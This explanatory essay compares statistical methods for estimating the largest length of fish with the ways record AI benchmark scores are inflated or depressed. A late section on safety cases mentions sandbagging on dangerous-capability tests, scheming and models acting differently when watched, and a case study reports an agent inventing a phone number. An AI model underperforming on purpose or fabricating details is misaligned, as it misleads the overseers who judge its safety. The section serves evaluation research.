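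Earlier in this dispute, *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit* (Milholland, Dong and Vijg, 2018) argued that it hardly matters in practice whether the chance of living far beyond 120 is zero or astronomically small, because either works as a de facto limit. That seems reasonable if the number of people who reach extreme ages stays about the same, but a practical limit of this kind depends on the number of observations. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance will probably not turn up in 1,000 draws, but it almost certainly will in 10 million.

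### Maximum length for a stated effort

Fisheries scientists have tried to estimate L∞ from the largest lengths. *On The Statistical Distribution of The Largest Lengths of Fish* (1988) was one attempt, and Formacion, Rongo and Sambilay returned to the subject in *Extreme value theory applied to the statistical distribution of the largest lengths* (1991). But even a perfect estimate of the upper endpoint of the length distribution would not be L∞, because L∞ is a mean length.

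Heather and colleagues ask only how long the largest fish is likely to be for a given amount of sampling. Their *fishmax* software estimates this length and its uncertainty from the largest fish in each of several samples of similar size. The samples can come from annual fishing competitions, scientific surveys or historical accounts, as long as they are comparable.

In a 2026 paper in *Reviews in Fish Biology and Fisheries*, Heather and colleagues describe two methods. One fits a general extreme value distribution, which covers all three families, to the sample maxima. The other, called the exact finite sample approach, assumes a shape for the distribution of lengths in the whole population and finds the version of it most likely to have produced those maxima. This second method can be used when samples are too small for the limiting shape to apply, but the assumed shape has to be about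 right. For that shape, the software uses a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve with its ends cut off.

They recommend reporting a "20-sample maximum", the length that the largest fish in a sample has a 1-in-20 chance of exceeding. In the bell-curve population above, it would be 133 cm for samples of 100 fish and 139 cm for samples of 1,000, so comparing two such figures requires knowing the sample sizes.

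Both methods gave unbiased estimates in tests where the population's lengths roughly followed a truncated bell curve. When the population had a heavier tail of large fish, both tended to underestimate the maximum by 5–15%. The extreme value method gave wider intervals but was less sensitive to a wrong assumption about the shape of the length distribution.

Heather and colleagues then applied the methods to 14 competition records for Australasian snapper. The extreme value method put the 20-sample maximum at 139 cm, with an 80% chance that it lies between 127 and 151 cm. The finite sample method gave 126 cm, with a range of 121 to 133 cm. The 13 cm difference comes from the methods, since both used the same records. The second range is half as wide, but that precision depends on the assumed distribution of lengths in the population, and 14 records are probably too few to check it. A snapper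 longer than 139 cm would not refute either estimate, because both are for the longest fish likely to be found in 20 samples, not the longest a snapper can grow.

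## How missing or extra large fish distort a fitted asymptote

The largest fish is only one measurement, so fisheries scientists often estimate L∞ from a whole catch instead. The most popular method of this kind depends on a few big fish almost as heavily as the L_max shortcut does, even though it uses thousands of lengths.

### The Powell-Wetherall plot

The Powell-Wetherall plot is a regression on length-frequency data (counts of fish by length class). It doesn't require the fish's ages, and Schwamborn calls it the most commonly used method for length-based analyses worldwide. Scientists typically use it to fix L∞ before estimating K.

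The reasoning behind it appears in Wetherall, Polovina and Ralston (1987), in *Estimating Growth and Mortality in Steady-State Fish Stocks from Length-Frequency Data*. Suppose that every fish follows the same von Bertalanffy curve, the death rate is constant and young fish join the stock at a steady rate. The mean length of all fish longer than some cut-off length Lc is then

Lc + (L∞ − Lc) / (1 + Z/K)

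With Z/K = 2, the average fish above any cut-off is a third of the way from the cut-off to L∞. The version of the plot in most software uses this relationship as follows:

1. Pool a year's catch and choose a series of cut-off lengths.
2. Calculate the mean length of all the fish above each cut-off.
3. Subtract the cut-off from that mean, and plot the difference against the cut-off.
4. Fit a straight line with intercept a and slope b. The estimates are L∞ = a/(−b) and Z/K = (1 + b)/(−b).

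If L∞ is 10 cm and Z/K is 2, fish above 4 cm average 6 cm and fish above 7 cm average 8 cm. The differences are 2 and 1 cm, so the line has a slope of −1/3 and an intercept of 10/3, which gives back L∞ = 10 and Z/K = 2. (The original version plots the mean itself against the cut-off and gives identical results.)

The estimate of L∞ is the length at which the line reaches zero, and the model predicts no fish longer than this. In extreme value theory, the model has a shape parameter ξ of −K/Z and an endpoint at L∞. L∞ is therefore an upper limit on the length of every fish in the model, rather than an average.

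### Why almost any catch gives a straight line

One axis of the plot shows the cut-off length, and the other shows the mean length of the fish above the cut-off minus the cut-off itself. Raising the cut-off by 1 cm usually raises that mean by less than 1 cm, so the difference shrinks. It must shrink almost to zero near the largest fish, because hardly any fish remain above the cut-off. The points also share most of their data, since a 9 cm fish counts toward the mean above 8 cm and above every lower cut-off. This overlap smooths out the scatter that would normally reveal a bad fit.

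A sample of ten fish, one at each whole centimetre from 1 to 10 cm, shows the effect. The lengths are arbitrary and don't reflect growth or death. For this sample and two altered versions of it, the table gives the difference between each cut-off and the mean length of the fish above it.

| Cut-off | Ten fish | Without the 9 and 10 cm fish | With an extra fish of 15 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 5.5 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
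| 2 cm | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| 4 cm | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| 6 cm | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 8 cm | 1.5 | – | 3.3 |
| Estimated L∞ | 11 cm | 9 cm | 16.2 cm |

The first two samples give perfectly straight lines. The third gives a nearly straight one that accounts for 99% of the variation, even though one extra fish has raised the estimate by almost half. Leaving the last few points out of the regression, as some software allows, wouldn't protect against the odd large fish here. The regression already stops at a cut-off of 8 cm, but the 15 cm fish is part of every mean.

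Schwamborn ran the same kind of test on 5,000 arbitrary data sets, with lengths from 0 to 10 cm and counts that fell, stayed level or rose with length. Hardly any could have come from a real population. All 5,000 produced straight downward lines, and over 95% of the estimates of L∞ were within 10% of L_max. Bell-shaped samples also gave straight lines, but their estimates averaged 25% above L_max. None of these samples had a true L∞, because the simulated fish neither grew nor died.

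A sample with a very heavy tail of large fish could break the pattern, because the gap between the cut-off and the mean length of the fish above it would widen as the cut-off rose. For most catches, though, a straight line isn't evidence that the model is right.

### Tests with a known answer

The plot can't detect a bad model, as arbitrary data show, but it might still work on fish that grow and die roughly as the model assumes. In 1987 Wetherall and colleagues tested it on simulated samples in which every fish followed the same growth curve. With 1,000 fish and a Z/K of 2 or 3, the average error in L∞ was under 1%.

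Schwamborn simulated fish populations in which the true asymptotic length, L∞, was always 10 cm. Most estimates were within 10% of that value under the best conditions he found, which included a ratio of mortality to growth (Z/K) near 2.2, a spread of only 5% in individual asymptotes and a sample that missed no large fish. When he varied all the conditions together, only 11% of 945 runs came within 10% of the true L∞, and 58% came within 30%. Most of the errors were overestimates, and the confidence intervals were often so narrow that they excluded the true value.

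Variation between individual fish caused much of the error. When individual asymptotes varied by more than 7%, most estimates were off by more than 10%, and when they varied by more than 15%, most were off by more than 30%. This variation biases the regression because the mix of small and large types changes as the length cut-off rises. Wetherall and colleagues had argued that it would cause no bias, because it leaves the expected mean length above a cut-off unchanged, which would be true if the mix were the same above every cut-off. In Schwamborn's populations the average asymptote was 10 cm, so every fish above a 10 cm cut-off must have a longer asymptote than average. The upper part of the plot therefore describes unusually large fish, and the line reaches zero too far to the right.

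Missing large fish can lower the estimate of L∞. In an experiment with otherwise ideal conditions, Schwamborn first halved the chance of catching large fish, and the estimates stayed within 10% of the true value. He then removed the largest size classes completely, which lowered L_max from 9.5 to 7 cm and the median estimate from 9.4 to 6.8 cm. Thinning out the large fish thus distorts the estimate much less than losing them altogether, but in a small sample, a single fish can determine whether they are thinned out or lost.

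### Why large fish go missing

Large fish tend to swim faster and are better at avoiding nets. Some gear, such as gill nets, mostly catches medium-sized fish. Older fish may move to deeper water, where nobody samples them. Fishers sometimes pick out the largest animals by hand or with harpoons, which raises the death rate at the sizes the plot relies on. But natural death rates often fall as fish grow, which has the opposite effect, leaving more large fish than a constant rate would predict. Schwamborn notes that the two errors might cancel, but calls that a very optimistic scenario.

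Even when a catch includes old fish, it is hard to tell their ages from their lengths. In *A hierarchical Bayesian approach to estimate growth parameters from length data*, Zhou, Martin and colleagues (2020) list slowing growth among the reasons why age groups often don't form separate peaks in length data, along with selective gear and year classes that live in different places. In a population with L∞ = 100 cm and K = 0.3, average fish of ages 1 and 2 differ by 19 cm, but those of ages 9 and 10 differ by less than 2 cm.

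A catch with no fish over 70 cm could mean that the fish stop growing at about 70 cm, that they die young, or that the biggest ones escape the net.

### Two curves for the same young fish

If a sample has no old fish, data from young fish can't substitute for them in estimating the asymptote. The table compares that population with one in which L∞ is 80 cm and K is 0.42, with t0 = 0 in both.

| Age | L∞ = 100 cm, K = 0.3 | L∞ = 80 cm, K = 0.42 | Difference |
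|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.9 cm | 27.4 cm | −1.5 cm |
| 2 | 45.1 cm | 45.5 cm | −0.3 cm |
| 3 | 59.3 cm | 57.3 cm | 2.0 cm |
| 5 | 77.7 cm | 70.2 cm | 7.5 cm |
| 10 | 95.0 cm | 78.8 cm | 16.2 cm |

Up to age 3, the curves stay within about 2 cm of each other. If the standard deviation of length at each age were 10% of the mean, it would be about 6 cm for three-year-olds, and either curve could fit a modest sample. By age 10 the curves are 16 cm apart, but only a sample that includes old fish would show the difference.

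The two curves agree early on because young fish grow at a rate of roughly K × L∞, which is 30 cm a year in one case and 34 in the other. A lower L∞ can match the same early growth if K is higher, so a fit to young fish may look excellent even when both values are wrong. (A plateau fitted to AI scores that are still climbing has the same weakness.)

### From a low L∞ to an optimistic assessment

K matters to fisheries managers because a fast-growing stock can usually replace its losses sooner. On the curve with K = 0.42, fish reach 95% of their asymptotic length in about 7 years instead of 10.

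The error also spreads through other estimates. Natural death rates are hard to measure, so scientists often calculate them from growth. One formula, which de Barros, Oliveira-Filho and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of traditional and bootstrapped methods for assessing data-poor fisheries*, apply to shrimp, is

M = 4.118 × K^0.73 × L∞^(−0.33)

where M is the natural death rate per year and L∞ is in centimetres. It gives 0.37 for the curve with L∞ = 100 and 0.51 for the one with L∞ = 80. Suppose tagging has shown that the total death rate is 0.80. Fishing then accounts for 0.43 on the first curve and 0.29 on the second, so the same fishery looks a third lighter because someone set L∞ too low.

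Real data on the Gulf corvina, a fish of the northern Gulf of California, show how this can happen. Fishers catch it in large numbers when it gathers to spawn, and two decades of overfishing have left few old fish. Bolser, Grüss and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of sample distribution on growth model output*, measured 749 corvina and read their ages from their ear bones. The fish formed two clusters. Many of the young ones were accidental catch from other fisheries, such as shrimping, while most of the larger ones came from the corvina fishery. Few were older than six.

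The researchers fitted several growth curves to these data. The estimates of L∞ ranged from 731 mm with the Schnute–Richards model, a more flexible curve with extra parameters, to 916 mm with the von Bertalanffy curve. All were below the length of the longest corvina in the sample, 1,013 mm. The Schnute–Richards model still scored best on the usual statistical criteria, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters.

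To see how much the uneven sample mattered, Bolser and colleagues added simulated fish until every age from one to eight had 200. They drew the lengths from a bell curve with the same mean and spread as the real fish of that age. L∞ rose from 916 to 951 mm for the von Bertalanffy curve and from 731 to 939 mm for the Schnute–Richards model. The von Bertalanffy curve now had the best statistical fit. Gaps in the original sample had apparently distorted the fit of the more flexible Schnute–Richards model.

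The added fish contain no new information about old corvina, since they copy the few that the researchers had. They only stop the crowded ages from dominating the fit, so 951 mm could still be wrong. Other support for the von Bertalanffy curve is also fairly weak. The researchers point out that 20 of 24 growth studies of related fish used it, which partly reflects habit. They also compared their results with an L∞ of 1,006 mm, calculated from the longest fish with Froese and Binohlan's formula, so the check relies on the L_max shortcut. (They seem to have entered the length in millimetres. In centimetres, the formula gives about 1,042 mm.)

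The choice of growth curve affected the assessment. Bolser and colleagues estimated how much spawning stock each young fish eventually contributes, as a share of what it would contribute without fishing. This share was 0.60 with the Schnute–Richards curve fitted to the original data, and between 0.42 and 0.53 with four other curves. The Schnute–Richards curve, which had the lowest L∞, thus made the stock look healthiest. Overfishing was still evident under every curve, with older adults caught at about twice the rate that would give the highest yield.

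### When the estimate is too high

Data on seabob shrimp from the coast of Brazil led to the opposite error. Shrimp have no ear bones or scales that show their age, so scientists often have only length data. de Barros and colleagues measured 5,725 shrimp from four fishing grounds over a year. The Powell-Wetherall plot gave an L∞ well above the length of the largest shrimp in the samples. A newer method, which fits L∞ and K together, gave an L∞ between 95 and 99 mm, well below the length of the largest shrimp. On average, the plot's estimates were more than 70% higher than the newer method's.

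An L∞ that is too high makes the death rate look too high. If shrimp grow to about 95 mm but an analyst assumes 160 mm, the analyst will conclude that shrimp between those lengths are missing because they died before they could grow that long. De Barros and colleagues found that an error of 20% in L∞ could lead to an error of more than 200% in the total death rate. This mistake would make a stock look more heavily fished than it is, so errors in L∞ do not always make fishing look lighter.

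Nobody knows the true L∞ of these shrimp, so the 70% figure is relative to the newer method's estimate. De Barros and colleagues acknowledge this, and also tested both methods on one simulated population with known values. The newer method came within 5% on L∞, K and the death rate. The Powell-Wetherall plot missed L∞ by just over 10%, K by almost 30% and the death rate by about 50%. This is better evidence that the plot does worse, though the errors are much smaller than the shrimp comparison suggests.

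The shrimp results also give reason for caution about the newer method. In three of the four fishing grounds, the median estimate of the natural death rate was higher than that of the total death rate, which would make the death rate from fishing negative despite a busy trawl fishery. The researchers mainly blame the formula for natural deaths, which comes from data on fish and may not suit a spiny animal that spends much of its time buried, but they acknowledge that the total could be wrong too.

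Older software made a low L∞ impossible to use. To estimate death rates from lengths, scientists first convert each length to an age by inverting the growth curve:

age = t0 − (1/K) × ln(1 − L/L∞)

The logarithm is undefined for a fish longer than L∞, so analysts had to choose an L∞ above L_max before they started, regardless of what the fish were like. De Barros and colleagues introduce a version that instead leaves out the size classes above L∞.

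### Fitting all the parameters together

The newer method does not fix L∞ first. It builds on ELEFAN, a program from the early 1980s that finds peaks in monthly length counts. As a group of young fish grows, its peak shifts to longer lengths from month to month, and ELEFAN scores a growth curve by how many peaks it passes through. A computer can then search for the combination of L∞, K and t0 with the best score.

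One search is not enough, because many combinations of L∞ and K score almost equally well. Schwamborn, Mildenberger and Taylor (2018), in *Assessing sources of uncertainty in length-based estimates of body growth*, tested this on 36,711 simulated fish with an L∞ of 80 cm and a K of 0.5. One search over a grid of values chose an L∞ of 105 cm and a K of 0.28, while another over a slightly different grid chose 80 cm and 0.49. A more advanced search algorithm, run repeatedly on the same data from different random starting points, gave values of L∞ from 64 to 119 cm. Running it once, or repeatedly from the same starting point, would have given only one of these values.

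Their remedy is bootstrapping, which uses the sample itself to estimate how much the results could vary:

1. From each month's catch, draw fish at random until the new sample is as large as the original. The same fish can be drawn more than once.
2. Fit L∞, K and t0 to the new sample, starting from a new random point.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the estimates.

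For the simulated fish, the median L∞ from this procedure was always within 4% of the true value and the median K within 10%. The ranges always included the true values.

Bootstrapping, however, can't replace fish that nobody caught. It draws only from the fish in the original sample, so if the net missed every fish over 70 cm, all 1,000 new samples will miss them too. The range may be narrow and still exclude the true L∞. When the original sample includes a few large fish, the range at least reflects some of the uncertainty. Schwamborn and colleagues found that the peaks for young fish hardly changed from one new sample to the next, while those for the largest fish changed completely. They conclude that catching a few more large fish each month can improve the estimates more than catching hundreds of small ones.

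Smaller samples can also shift the estimates themselves. Taufani and Matsuishi (2024), in *Precision of Estimated Growth Parameters of Yellowfin Tuna*, applied bootstrapped fitting to 14,190 tuna that Indonesian longline boats had caught over two years. With all the data, the mean estimates were an L∞ of 166.5 cm and a K of 0.76. With a random tenth of the data, they were 194.9 cm and 0.34. The fitted asymptote rose by 17%, even though removing fish from a sample cannot raise L_max.

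With the full data, Taufani and Matsuishi's estimates of L∞ varied by 9.3% around their mean. After they discarded fits they considered biologically implausible, the variation fell to 2.6% for L∞ but was still 23% for K. The true values are unknown, so we can't tell from the study which estimate is closest.

Other remedies use information from outside the sample. *Modelling the growth of Chilean jack mackerel* lists several, including fixing L∞ when large fish are missing and using Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior knowledge. Both can work if the outside information is good. If the fixed value of L∞ is instead based on the largest fish in the same catch, the original problem returns. If the sample contains almost no old fish, a Bayesian estimate of L∞ will mostly reflect the prior assumption.

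Measurements of growth in large fish are more informative. Schwamborn and colleagues recommend combining length data with age or tagging data, and their software, *Bootstrap-Based Methods for the Study of Fish Stocks and Aquatic Populations* (2025), now accepts all three. Even a few tagged fish could help distinguish the two curves in the earlier table. In the year after tagging, an average fish of 70 cm would grow about 8 cm if L∞ is 100 cm and K is 0.3, but only about 3 cm if L∞ is 80 cm and K is 0.42.

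## What the highest AI score so far depends on

The best score on a benchmark can move by several points even when the models don't change. Testing more models tends to raise it, because one of them will probably score high by chance. Giving each model too few attempts or too little computing time lowers it. Similarly, variation between individuals makes the largest fish in a catch longer, and mortality makes it shorter.

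### How selection inflates the best score

Suppose that 20 models all have a true accuracy of 70%, meaning that each would answer 70% of an endless supply of similar questions correctly. On a test of 200 questions, their scores will vary by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 3.2 percentage points

If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the highest score will average about 76%, even though no model in the group has a true accuracy above 70%. A fish's length can be measured with little error, but a model that scores 76% may well have a lower true accuracy. Longer tests reduce the problem. With 2,000 questions, the highest score would average about 72%.

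The real effect is usually smaller, because the models answer the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that even unrelated models tend to find the same questions easy or hard. A test that happens to contain many easy questions raises every score, so only luck that the models don't share can favour one of them. (For the same reason, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends comparing two models question by question, so that the shared luck cancels.) If the correlation between the models' scores is ρ, the winner's average excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). In the example, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the expected best score from 76% to 74%, and a correlation of 0.9 lowers it to 72%.

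Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the inflation on 14 real benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks with 173 entries as of February 2026. For this benchmark, they used a form of bootstrapping that drew 5,000 samples of 268 tasks each. Each time, they ranked all the entries again and measured how far the new winner's score on those tasks exceeded its score on all 500. They averaged these differences and scaled the average down to fit the full test.

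The two tied leaders had scored 79.2%, and the method gave an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. If all 173 entries had been equally good and their errors independent, the inflation would have been about 5 points. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points, so a single new record there is weak evidence of a better model. An inflated record can also make later progress look slower, because the next model has to beat a score that was partly luck.

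Inflation was worst on the shortest tests. The corrections were 3.9 and 3.1 points on two tests with only 50 tasks each, and about 0.1 on a test with 988. Halving the inflation takes roughly four times as many tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues picked winners on one half of each benchmark's tasks and tested them on the other half. The winners' scores had been too high by 2.4 points on average, and the correction reduced the error to 0.7. The correction covers only the luck of which tasks are in the test, so it can't detect whether a developer ran many versions and reported only one.

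### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates players' strength from their wins and losses. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models there and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release.

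To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200. The best of 20 scored about 50 points higher, which on the usual Elo scale means winning 57% of votes against an average variant. The paper's summary of the same section gives about 100 points from 10 variants, probably a leftover from an earlier version. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

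The leaderboard's operators, Arena, disputed much of this. They said that any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows, and that the intervals around the two identical copies' scores overlapped, so the gap was noise. They also objected that the simulation, in the version they had seen, drew scores from a bell curve whose width was arbitrary and determined the result. They estimated the effect of testing 50 variants at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, falling toward zero as new users vote. Still, they promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, they would mark its scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in.

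Much of the disagreement comes from counting two different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, separates choosing a better variant from choosing one that got a lucky score. A developer who finds the best of 27 variants has found a better model, which deserves a higher score. Only the part of its score that comes from luck is inflation, and fresh votes remove it. The operators are right about that, but their figure of 11 points may be too low for models with few votes. The intervals around the identical copies suggest a standard error of about 10 points. With errors that large, the highest-scoring of 50 independent copies would score more than 20 points too high.

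Outsiders usually don't know how many variants a developer tried, so they can't work out how much luck to expect. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being convincing. The answer depends on how alike the variants are. With 27 variants, a convincing lead has to be as large as it would be with between 5 and 19 independent tries.

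Chance variation in the scores of similar models can also be less correlated than it first appears. Yang and Chen studied five versions of one small model on two tests, MMLU with 14,042 questions and GSM8K with 1,319. Across all the questions together, the correlation between versions was 0.90. But many leaderboards give each test equal weight, and GSM8K then accounts for 91% of the chance variation in the average. The versions agreed much less on GSM8K, so the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46. By the formula above, selection would inflate the best score more than twice as much as it would at a correlation of 0.90.

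### Attempts that succeed once in a while

If a model solves a task in 10% of independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65%

A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while one who allows 50 has a more than 99% chance of recording a success. This figure assumes that the attempts are independent, but real attempts are less so because a model often repeats its own mistakes.

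More attempts are only useful if someone can tell which one succeeded. When a model makes ten attempts at a program that has to pass a set of tests, a user can throw away nine failures and keep the one that works. If a model gives ten different answers to a history question, one may be right, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't pick it out. On multiple-choice questions, one success among several attempts means very little, because random guessing among four options finds the right one at least once in ten tries 94% of the time.

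In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured both effects at the UK's AI Security Institute. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, with far larger token budgets than testers normally allow. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The models could also submit answers repeatedly. In one condition they were told whether each answer was correct, and in the other only that it had been saved.

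| Benchmark | Usual budget → budget tested (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from resubmitting, with feedback | Gain from resubmitting, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 → 5 million | 11.9 | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million → 10 million | 11.7 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million → 10 million | 1.3 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
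| SWE-Bench Pro (software tasks) | 16 million → 30 million | 0.3 | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 → 10 million | 0.3 | 15.7 | 12.7 |

Gains are in percentage points, averaged over the models. The gains from resubmitting compare a model's first answer with its best one, so they overlap with the gains from a larger budget and can't be added to them.

On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback nearly tripled the gain from resubmitting. Such feedback is realistic for code, which a computer can run, but less realistic for expert questions whose answers may be unknown. The scoring was generous even without feedback, because the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse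 one. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro did not change, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only 12 problems and the gains differed widely between models. The pattern across benchmarks is more reliable. Extra computing time raised scores a lot on some tests and hardly at all on others. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a flat result may come from their set-up, and different tools or a different way of dividing the budget might still help. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the same total budget over ten short runs instead of one long run raised the success rate from 42% to 61%, counting a question as solved if any run got it right. On FrontierMath, however, three of the newer models did worse when the budget was split.

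The software around a model also affects its score. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.2% with each of two agent programs, which let a model run commands and edit files, and 76.8% with a third. The entries also used different reasoning settings, and part of the 2.4-point gap could be due to chance.

Small budgets can also hide progress. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving fairly early as their budgets grew, while most newer ones kept improving. If testers gave every generation the same small budget, the highest score so far could level off even though the newest models would outscore older ones at larger budgets.

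### Correcting for luck and for lack of effort

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) try to correct for both problems. They had 21 models answer every question in 16 benchmarks ten times, then compared the best single model's score on each benchmark with the score a perfect selector could get from the whole group.

| How the answer is chosen | Average score | Average reduction in errors | Score on Terminal-Bench |
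|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | – | 40.8% |
| Best model for each question | 88.8% | 54% | 49.0% |
| All 21 models answer once, and a perfect judge picks | 91.7% | 66% | 57.4% |
| All 21 models answer ten times, and a perfect judge picks | 95.2% | 82% | 74.2% |

The 54% figure assumes that someone knows in advance which model is most likely to get each question right. Estimating it by taking the model with the most correct answers out of ten gives too high a score, because that model may have been lucky. If all 21 models had a 50% chance of getting a question right, the top scorer would still get about 79% of its ten answers right on average. Fowler and colleagues therefore calculate how the result falls as the number of answers per model grows, fit a curve, and extend it to an unlimited number of answers. The correction lowers the average score from 89.4%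 to 88.8%, and the score on one coding benchmark from 53.6% to 49.1%.

The corrected score is therefore also an asymptote, the value that a fitted curve approaches. The simplest version of the curve fits well only with about 50 answers per model. The researchers had ten, so they used a more flexible version. They checked the method on artificial data with known answers and against a second statistical model, but acknowledge that the extrapolation is uncertain.

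The 82% figure depends on a judge that never makes a mistake and costs nothing. A program's tests can come close if they are thorough. On multiple-choice questions, however, a high score with such a judge is little evidence of ability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that normally have four options, one answer from each of the 21 models was enough to score 100%, but 21 random guessers with the same judge would score 99.8%.

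The paper's subtitle is "Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance", but the average score rises by only about 13 points. The 82% is an average of the percentage reductions in errors on each benchmark, which gives a lot of weight to easy tests. A rise from 97.4% to 100% counts as a 100% reduction, while the rise from 40.8% to 74.2% on Terminal-Bench counts as 56%. Across all the benchmarks, average errors fall from 17.6% to 4.8%, a reduction of 73%. The extra attempts are also expensive, raising the average cost on Terminal-Bench from about $2.60 to $123.

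The best single score on Terminal-Bench was 41%, but for about three quarters of the tasks, at least one of the models could find a working solution within ten attempts. Someone who looked only at the best score might have guessed that the models were far from solving most of the tasks.

### Average and best-case performance

A benchmark average measures how often a model succeeds under fixed conditions, while a capability ceiling is the most it can do under good ones. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that the two need different tests. Measuring an average requires running many tasks and counting every failure. Finding the best case requires only a few tasks, but each needs a large budget and some freedom to clear obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, an agent may fail a web task because it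 meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. A benchmark would record a failure, but a person watching a single run can solve the puzzle and let the agent continue.

Cost is another reason to separate them. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, for about $20,000. Nobody is likely to repeat the experiment hundreds of times to get a precise average.

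Kapoor and colleagues tried their approach by asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, took about 45 minutes to write and submit a breathing-exercise app, which Apple approved ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Development and submission accounted for $25 of that, and most of the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied.

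People stepped in five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, a software crash or the researchers' own approval step. The other was avoidable and happened because the agent had lost track of its login details. The finished app also had a sound switch that did nothing, and the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form.

The researchers told the agent that it was being evaluated. This would be a problem in a test of whether an AI system behaves well, because the system might behave differently when it thinks nobody is watching. It matters much less in a test of ability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so, even if it knew about the test.

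A success sets only a lower bound on the best an agent can do, since the same agent might manage something harder with more money or better tools, although Kapoor and colleagues describe the aim as finding the "upper bound". They acknowledge that a success is also weak evidence of reliability. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. They therefore recommend reporting how often an agent succeeds for a given amount of spending, where testers can afford it. When people help the agent, readers also need a record of each intervention to judge how much of the work it did alone.

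### When a failed test is the evidence for safety

A verified success shows that a model can do a task with at least one set-up, but a failure shows only that it didn't do the task with the effort the testers made. This matters most when a developer argues that a model is safe because it failed a test of a dangerous ability.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) calls this an inability argument and notes that such tests assume the model is doing its best. That assumption fails if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Even if the model does its best, a test can miss an ability if the testers allow too few attempts. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt will fail ten independent attempts in a row 90% of the time, but someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. For some dangerous tasks, such as breaking into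 a computer, that person would also know when an attempt had worked.

McFadyen and colleagues report that all ten models tested on 71 hacking exercises were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens per run. Their scores at that point are lower bounds on what they could do, so they can't serve as ceilings in an argument that the models are safe.

Google DeepMind has published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because tests showed that it lacked the necessary stealth or awareness of its situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by a team of outside reviewers, praises the company for setting out its argument so openly but raises several concerns. The reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools, memory and other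 software that people might attach to it. They also point out that developers are working to improve some of the abilities that the tests measured to make products more useful, so the argument should state what evidence would invalidate it.

The reviewers also question the link between the tests and the danger. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. An AI system with access to such an update might cause similar damage without much stealth, so failing a stealth test would not rule out such damage.

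A failed test is better evidence that a model lacks a capability when the testers tried at least as hard as a well-funded attacker could, and when the score stopped rising long before the budget ran out. Developers have more reason to try that hard on some tests than on others. A company that wants to top a leaderboard gains from trying many variants and set-ups, but one that wants to show that its model is safe may gain from stopping early. A single model's published scores could therefore be too high on one test and too low on another.

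## Ceilings fitted to record AI scores, and how they fared

Luck, budgets and incentives distort the best score, but researchers still use it to estimate ceilings. Krakauer fits growth curves to record scores, much as fisheries scientists fit them to fish lengths. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) treat the record itself as the ceiling in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. Zhang and colleagues instead use a high percentile of many models' scores.

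### Growth curves through record scores

Krakauer mainly asks whether AI models have something like the general intelligence that psychologists infer from people's correlated test scores. The data cover 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. On a set of five benchmarks, one common factor accounts for 90% of the variation among the 19 models with complete scores. The growth curves are a minor part of the paper. They describe how scores rose and when benchmarks stopped separating the best models, and Krakauer doesn't infer a limit on AI from them.

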